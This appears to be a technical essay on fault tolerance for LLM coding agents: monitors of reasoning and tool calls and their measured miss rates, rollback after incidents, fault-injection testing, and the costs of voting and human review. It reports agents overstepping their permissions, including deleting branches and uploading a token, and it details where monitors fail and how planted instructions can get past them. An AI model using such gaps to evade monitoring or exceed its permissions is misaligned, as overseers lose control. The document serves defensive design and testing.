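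Visible reasoning is the weakest point of run-time monitoring. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) presents OpenAI research in which better initial training and some design changes improved models' ability to reason without writing the steps down. The research used imperfect proxies for monitorability, but it suggests that models become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

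Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, shares the concern. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning, which makes it more urgent to monitor internal activity directly. Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate this activity into text, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defense.

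Monitors of tool calls depend less on what the model writes about itself, and they may also catch more dangerous commands than people do. In the study behind Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the monitor would have stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts, much as Willison had warned. However, they weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about the outcome.

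The monitor does far worse when the line between allowed and forbidden actions is unclear. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test that placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Over 253 actions, the monitor missed 81% of those that exceeded what was allowed and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the rest. Anthropic's own analysis helps explain this. In most of the misses it examined, the monitor had identified the danger but treated a vague request, such as "clean up the PR", as permission.

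There is less evidence about planted instructions. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models with the monitor on, but only about 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the test shows little about what the monitor adds. The safety company Apollo Research ran a more demanding test, using artificial attacks designed to find the monitor's weak spots. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, it still missed 7% of the attacks.

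For call 18, a monitor like this is a useful addition to the approved list of packages and a poor replacement for it.

### Stopping the run and finding the bad call

After a serious alarm, the orchestrator first stops every tool, including those sub-agents are using, and any payment or email it has scheduled for later. It revokes the run's passwords and access keys. It then copies the log and the files to a place the agent can't reach, since the next steps will change them.

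Somebody then has to find the bad call, which may have come long before the alarm. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Shaokun Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can do this. It used failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. In each log, people had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The models named the right agent at most 53.5% of the time and the right step at most 14.2% of the time. They were better at identifying the agent when given the whole log at once, and better at identifying the step when they went through the log step by step. Current models are much stronger, but a design shouldn't depend on one of them picking the bad call out of 40.

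Two methods from 2026 narrow the search for a fault without identifying the faulty step. Han uses the gateway's record to sort attacks by whether the model refused, the model stopped partway, the agent's software blocked the action, or the attack succeeded. This shows the designer which layer to strengthen. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their descriptions of internal activity to agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents were better at finding what was wrong with it than agents without the descriptions. This is useful if the fault lies in the model's weights.

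When the alarm concerns something concrete, a plain text search may be enough to find the source. If the monitor stops the installation of a hostile package, for example, the designer can search for where the package's name first appears. If it first appears in a web page, the page probably caused the call to go wrong. If it first appears in a reply, the router, the provider or the model may be at fault. The designer can test a suspicion by restoring the state before the suspect call, substituting a sound reply and rerunning the rest. This takes several reruns because a single one may differ by chance.

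### Restoring a sound state

The orchestrator next discards everything that depends on the bad call. To find it all, the orchestrator marks the bad reply, then every call whose prompt contained marked text, then every file, note or summary that those calls wrote, and repeats this until it finds nothing new. If an earlier run wrote the notes file, the search must also cover other runs that read it. Truong-Le and colleagues list similar repairs, including cleaning the agent's memory, undoing changes to installed packages and removing poisoned documents.

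In an ordinary agent loop, discarding everything that depends on a bad call leaves very little. If call 7 misdescribed a function and the alarm comes just before the push, replies 8 to 38 all depend on that mistake. The orchestrator restores the files and the prompt as they were after call 6 and repeats 32 calls instead of all 38, so finding the exact step saves little in a run this short.

In longer runs, going back too far is safer than not going back far enough. Restoring an earlier state requires extra calls, but a state saved after the bad call still contains the fault. The orchestrator therefore needs to keep several saved states, including some old ones.

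The rerun should avoid whatever caused the fault, so finding the source matters even in a short run. The orchestrator can connect directly to the provider if a router is implicated, or leave out a poisoned page. Claude Code's monitor takes a lighter approach and returns the refusal to the agent, which looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, the session stops to ask a person, or the process ends if nobody is there.

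This means a false alarm does little harm, but it also gives a hijacked agent more chances to get a harmful action past the check. A single refused installation or push should stop the run.

Sometimes no model can be trusted with the rerun. Lui Sha, who preferred one reliable implementation to three that vote, developed the Simplex architecture for this situation. A complex controller does the normal work while a simple, thoroughly verified one stands by. A decision module switches to the simple controller while that controller can still bring the system back to safety. The switch must happen in time because a simple autopilot can't rescue an aircraft that is already out of control.

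The example agent's simple controller can be a short program that makes no model calls. It leaves the main branch unchanged, saves the private copy for inspection and tells a person that the bug still needs fixing. The shop keeps running its old billing program, which still has the bug. The switch to the simple controller has to happen before the push, because after that the shop may no longer be running the old program.

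### What a rollback cannot undo

Once something has left the machine, the orchestrator or a person can only try to limit the consequences.

| Action | What is still possible | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sent message | Sending a correction | The recipient may already have acted on it |
| Payment | Asking for the money back | The recipient may refuse or have moved it |
| Leaked password or key | Replacing it | Anything an intruder did in the meantime |
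| Leaked customer data | Warning the customers | The stranger's copy |
| Installed hostile package | Rebuilding the machine from a clean copy | Anything the code sent out |
| Push to the main branch | Reversing the change and warning colleagues | Copies and releases made before the reversal |

Anthropic's incident log describes a case where an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, and another where an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Engineers could probably restore the branches from another copy, but they would need to replace the token even if nobody had misused it.

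A rollback can also lead the agent to repeat an outside action. If the orchestrator restores a state from before a payment, the new run may pay the same bill again. The orchestrator needs a list of completed outside actions that survives the rollback. Each payment on the list should have a unique number so that the bank can reject a duplicate. After an incident, people can also use the list to see whom to warn.

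### Halting the agent with false alarms

An attacker who cannot make the agent do harm may still be able to stop it from working. If the orchestrator ends a run whenever a web page contains text that looks like a planted instruction, anyone who can add a comment to a popular page can halt every run that reads it. Requiring two replicas to agree creates the same weakness, because a router that relays one replica's replies can block every installation by changing them.

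One remedy is to fit the response to what triggered the alarm. Claude Code's input check adds a warning to suspicious web pages and files instead of stopping the session. If the action that follows is dangerous, the monitor blocks only that action. The example agent's orchestrator could drop a suspicious page and use another. If two replicas disagreed, it could query a third through a separate router, which would also help show which of the first two was at fault.

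Too many alarms can also exhaust reviewers, and a real alarm is easier to miss among hundreds of false ones. The orchestrator can group alarms by source, so that 300 caused by one page need only one decision. It should never switch off the monitor when the queue is full, because an attacker could then disable the monitor by filling the queue. Instead, it can hold back installations and pushes while the agent continues to read files, edit the private copy and run tests.

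## Testing the design with injected faults and adding up its cost

At an alteration rate of 0.001, 300 ordinary runs of the example agent would contain about 12 altered replies. Probably at most one would fall on the package installation or the push, so normal use would hardly show whether the voter, the checks and the monitor work. Testers can instead replace replies on purpose and observe what the agent does, a method called fault injection.

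### A test procedure

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) specifies an injected fault by where it enters, when it takes effect and what change it makes. For the example agent, a fault might enter where replies reach the orchestrator, take effect at call 7, and replace the description of a billing function with a false one. A full test could go as follows:

1. Choose tasks whose results ordinary code can check. Run each several times without faults, and save every prompt, reply and tool output.
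2. Repeat a saved run up to one call, replace that call's reply, and let the agent continue with real calls.
3. Do this for every call with a random error, such as a reply cut off in mid-sentence, then with a plausible wrong answer, and then with a harmful instruction, such as a request to install a hostile package.
4. Replace several replies together, in the combinations that the fault assumption allows. If it allows a hostile router, replace all three replicas of call 18 and the checker's verdict too.
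5. Repeat each fault that caused harm, with the proposed remedy switched on and off.

The tester should write the "hostile" package, and it should only record that it ran. The agent should work in a sandbox with fake passwords.

With 40 calls and three kinds of replacement, each task needs 120 single-fault runs. The replies before the fault come from the saved run, so a faulted run makes only 19.5 new calls on average. Ten tasks therefore need about 23,000 calls instead of 48,000. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) does something similar with tool outputs. It reuses the saved outputs until the agent departs from the original run, and it lets a developer test a fix against the same fault.

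### What to record

For each run, the tester needs to know whether the task succeeded, what harm the agent did, when an alarm went off, and how long the agent took to return to a sound state. The tester should also confirm that the fault reached its target. In the main experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 318 of 16,200 planned faults never did, and counting those runs would have made the systems look more robust.

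Harm is best measured in the outside system, because the agent's own log may be wrong. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, interrupted tool actions, for example by crashing the agent after it had updated a support ticket but before it had recorded the update. Simple versions of the agent repeated the action in 117 of 200 such trials. The full version, which gave each action a unique identifier that the target checked, never did. Counting only duplicate actions would have missed another failure. A version that kept the identifiers but did not query the target also avoided repeats, but after a crash of this kind it could not determine whether the action had taken place in any of 100 trials.

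Task success can also hide earlier errors. In one of Zhou's tests, the system with an extra path for evidence completed every faulted task, but an agent had accepted wrong evidence at some point in 97.2% of the runs. A small change to the task might make such a run fail.

When an agent relies on a false reply, the tester should check whether contrary evidence was already in the prompt. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,191 faulted runs on shopping and airline tasks. In one fault type, a tool reports that it has changed a flight booking when it has not. Across all the faults, 44 runs relied on the false information and also received evidence against it, but the evidence arrived before the agent first used the information in only 17 of them. In the other 27, the agent looked too late rather than ignoring evidence it already had. An orchestrator that reads the booking back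 before continuing would fix that.

Ordinary code should score the results where possible. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) replaced one value in an agent's first tool call with a plausible wrong one, such as Manchester for London, much as a hostile router might. Over 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, wrong results rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. A majority vote of three language models on the same answers showed an increase of only 2.5 points, because their reference texts described the task instead of giving the answer.

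Gurram also tested a rule-based monitor that took about 7 microseconds per run. It reduced wrong answers mainly by withholding answers, and it did no better than a monitor that withheld the same number at random. Any test of a monitor needs this comparison, because stopping a random 20% of runs also prevents about 20% of the harm.

### Results of fault-injection studies

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 kinds of fault into three multi-agent systems by changing prompts, rewriting replies or misdirecting messages. MetaGPT writes programs, Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and Camel shops on a simulated website. Each system ran on GPT-5 and on the weaker DeepSeek-V3. The table covers the tasks each system solved without a fault and gives the share it still solved with one.

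| Fault | System | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan that nobody can carry out | MetaGPT | 44% | 56% |
| A plan that nobody can carry out | Table-Critic | Over 89% | Over 89% |
| False statements in a reply | MetaGPT | 23% | 45% |
| Errors, after an instruction to trust other agents | Table-Critic | 71% | 6% |
| Repeated or misdirected messages | MetaGPT | Over 93% | Over 93% |

Table-Critic recovered from bad plans because one of its agents judges each answer and sends faulty ones back. When the researchers told that judge to trust the other agents without checking, it obeyed when running on GPT-5 but often did not when running on DeepSeek-V3. Using a stronger model therefore doesn't protect the system if an attacker can rewrite the judge's instructions. MetaGPT handled repeated messages well because ordinary code discards them.

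Correcting the immediate error did not always lead to a completed task. Running on DeepSeek-V3, MetaGPT detected and corrected every wrong choice of tool but completed only 72% of those tasks.

Some of these losses may be ordinary variation, because Jia and colleagues ran each task only once per condition. Without injected faults, Table-Critic on GPT-5 solved 87% of its tasks. In the extreme case where every task had the same 87% chance of success in each run, 13% of the solved tasks would fail on a second fault-free run. Bu and colleagues measured this variation by repeating one model's runs with random sampling turned off, and the results differed on at most 4 of 120 problems.

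AgentChaos, an open-source test kit, changes the model's replies before they reach the agent, so the tester does not have to change the agent. Its 65 faults include error messages, empty replies and replies cut to 30% of their length. They can occur once, at random, in the first three calls, or in every call. On a programming test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the faults lowered the success rate of MapCoder, a pipeline, by an average of 48.6 percentage points, and that of EvoMAC, which revises its programs repeatedly, by 18.5 points.

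AgentChaos concludes that the systems rank the same on all four models it tested. Its figures support this only for MapCoder, which lost the most on every model. A system of debating agents lost the second most with Claude and the least with GPT-5.2.

Cut-off replies did more damage than error messages, and attempts to diagnose them from the agent's output succeeded only 4.3% of the time. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) points out that an agent can retry after an error message, but a silently cut-off result gives it no error to reflect on. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in messages between agents. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in a failed task. Among the failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble, but the share was 76.2% when part of the message was missing. A test that injects only crashes and timeouts will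 therefore make an agent look safer than it is.

### How many runs are enough

If each independent trial has a probability *p* of failing, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

An agent with no failures in 300 trials could still have a failure rate of 1%. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which injects faults into tool calls, used 20 tasks with two trials per configuration. An agent that passed all 40 runs could still have a failure rate of 7.2%.

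Injection makes small risks easier to measure. Suppose the tester alters call 18 or call 39 in 300 runs and no harm follows. Then at most about 1% of such alterations lead to harm. If real alterations affect these calls in 0.2% of runs, the risk is at most about 0.002% per run. Showing this without injection would take about 150,000 harmless runs. The estimate depends on the assumed alteration rate and on the injected replies being like real altered ones.

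The trials also have to be independent, and repeated trials of the same few tasks are not. Xu ran 7,513 trials on each of two computers, but they reused 24 cases. In one comparison of repeated actions, if every trial is treated as independent, the probability of seeing such a large difference by chance is about 10⁻¹⁹. The comparison involved only 12 cases, of which eight favoured the full system and four were tied. Counting cases instead of trials raises the probability to about 0.8%. The difference is probably real, but the evidence is much weaker than it appears when every trial is counted separately. For the example agent, 300 trials on 100 different bugs would be better than 300 trials on ten.

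### Testing against an attacker who adapts

An average over a fixed set of faults is a poor guide to what an attacker who can choose the fault could achieve. Rubey and colleagues put random two-bit faults into a model's weights and then tested it with planted instructions. On average, the faults barely changed the attack success rate, which was 32.7% without them and 32.5% with them. The researchers then took one fault that had let an attack through and used it in every test. Attack success rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% on office-chat tasks, while the model completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks than before.

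An attacker can also look for cases the test left out. The policy gate described earlier stopped every attack in its fixed test, but it stopped none when the hostile code was on an approved site.

Attackers also have an advantage because they can make more attempts than testers. A weakness that works once in 1,000 tries has a 74% chance of going unnoticed in 300 trials, but an attacker who makes 3,000 independent tries has a 95% chance of at least one success. A real attacker will usually do better, because each failure can help to improve the next attempt.

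An adaptive test therefore needs a person or agent whose job is to cause harm. The tester should know the whole design, including the approved lists, the checker's prompt and the voter's rule, and be free to revise the attack after each failure. The useful result is the number of attempts, the time and the money that the first successful attack took. After the designer fixes the weakness, a different tester should attack the new version, because the first may keep to familiar methods.

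The attacks must also be designed to succeed. Han built a set of attacks to show which layer of an agent stops each one, so their success rate does not measure what a determined attacker could achieve.

Both kinds of test need repeating when a model, prompt or tool changes. Amazon Web Services' guidance, *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, recommends running fault-injection experiments at least monthly, with a target recovery time for each.

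### What voting saves in the example agent

If each reply has a 0.001 probability of being altered, the reply to call 18 or call 39 is altered in 0.2% of runs. Making each of these calls three times and voting adds four calls, or 10%. The token bill rises somewhat more, because late calls carry long prompts. If the prompt grows by the same amount at every call and the provider doesn't discount repeated text, the four calls add about 14% to the bill.

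How much voting helps depends on whether the replies are altered independently. If they are, voting cuts the risk at these two calls from 0.2% to about 0.0006%, assuming the worst case in which altered replies agree with each other. If a tenth of the alterations hit all three replicas, as in the shared-cause model used for separately written programs, the risk is about 0.02%. If one router can alter every reply, voting does not reduce the risk.

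Even clean replicas can go wrong, because all three read the same history. Of the 38 calls before the push, 37 are ordinary calls, and in about 3.7% of runs at least one of these returns an altered reply. If one in ten of those alterations later leads to a harmful installation or push, that adds a risk of 0.37%, almost twice the risk from direct hits. A vote on the two dangerous calls does not reduce this added risk. Voting on all 40 calls would, but it takes 120 calls, and the voter would have to compare pieces of code that rarely match.

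### The designs compared

The next table adds the direct and indirect risks together. It makes these assumptions:

- Alterations are independent, except in the last column, and every altered reply at call 18 or 39 is harmful.
- One in ten altered ordinary replies leads to harm.
- A model call takes 10 seconds, and waiting for the slowest of three parallel replicas takes 3 seconds more.
- The checker misses 20% of harmful actions and rejects 5% of good ones.
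- The human reviewer misses half of the harmful changes, and the checker's misses are independent of the reviewer's.

The monitor's 17% miss rate and 0.4% false-alarm rate are the ones Anthropic measured for Claude Code, but the misses involved agents overstepping their permission, not altered replies. The figures for CaMeL, which separates planning from reading, were also measured, but on other tasks.

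| Design | Model calls | Added delay | Lost or delayed tasks | Risk per run | Risk if a hostile router carries every call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra protection | 40 | None | None | 0.57% | Up to 100% |
| Vote on calls 18 and 39 | 44 | 6 seconds | Runs without a majority | 0.37% | Up to 100% |
| Vote on all calls | 120 | 2 minutes | Runs without a majority | 0.002% | Up to 100% |
| Checker on both actions | 42 | 20 seconds | 10% of runs need a retry | 0.11% | Up to 100% |
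| Monitor on both actions | About 42 | 20 seconds | 0.8% of runs stop | 0.10% | Up to 100% |
| CaMeL | 2.8 times the input tokens | Not measured | 13 points lower success with the strongest models | 0.1% from the planning reply, plus false values | Anything the policies allow |
| Approved packages, push to a branch, human review | 39 | One review | Runs that need an unlisted package wait | 0.19% | Only code that the reviewer accepts |
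| The same, with a checker on the final change | 40 | One review and 10 seconds | 5% of runs also need a retry | 0.04% | Only code that the reviewer accepts |

Voting on every call gives the lowest risk only if the alterations are independent. If a tenth of them hit all three replicas, the risk rises from 0.002% to about 0.06%, which is higher than the last design's 0.04%, and voting takes three times as many calls. The last design mainly takes up the reviewer's time. It makes no more model calls than the unprotected agent, because the orchestrator pushes the code without calling the model.

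In Xu's experiment, a gate that refused unauthorized actions before they started blocked all 100 and did not slow the system down. The full version, with a durable record of each action, recovery after crashes and protected logs, handled only about a seventh as many actions per second. On the slower computer, that meant about a third of a second per action, which hardly matters to an agent that takes two risky actions in a run of several minutes. Refusing to finish an action without a log entry was more disruptive, leaving 75 of 100 actions unresolved when Xu made writing the log fail.

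The most uncertain number in the comparison is the 10% chance that an altered ordinary reply leads to harm, which the injection test can measure. Voting on the two dangerous calls leaves less risk than the checker only if the true figure is below about 1.4%. About 220 runs with an altered ordinary reply, none leading to harm, would show with 95% confidence that the figure is below 1.4%.

### What to pay for first

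If the designer expects only independent chance errors, the checker should come first. It adds two calls and reduces risk by 0.46 percentage points, while the vote adds four calls and reduces it by 0.20. Repeating the original request to the step after a lossy one also adds little overhead. A vote on call 18 is a sensible next addition, because package names are easy to compare.

When one router can alter any reply, the first step is to connect directly to the provider, which adds no calls. If that is impossible, the approved list, the separate branch and the human review should come before any extra model calls. More replicas through the same router would waste money, and a checker is worth paying for only if its calls take a different route.

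If the main danger is web pages written by strangers, the first calls to add should be quarantined ones that read the pages and can return only a name from the approved list. Five pages would add five calls, or 12.5%. If the pages have different authors, the orchestrator can also count the five answers as votes on the package without making more calls. The calls that write the fix can still read the project's files directly, because those files are sound under this fault assumption. The agent should therefore keep much of the task success that CaMeL loses.
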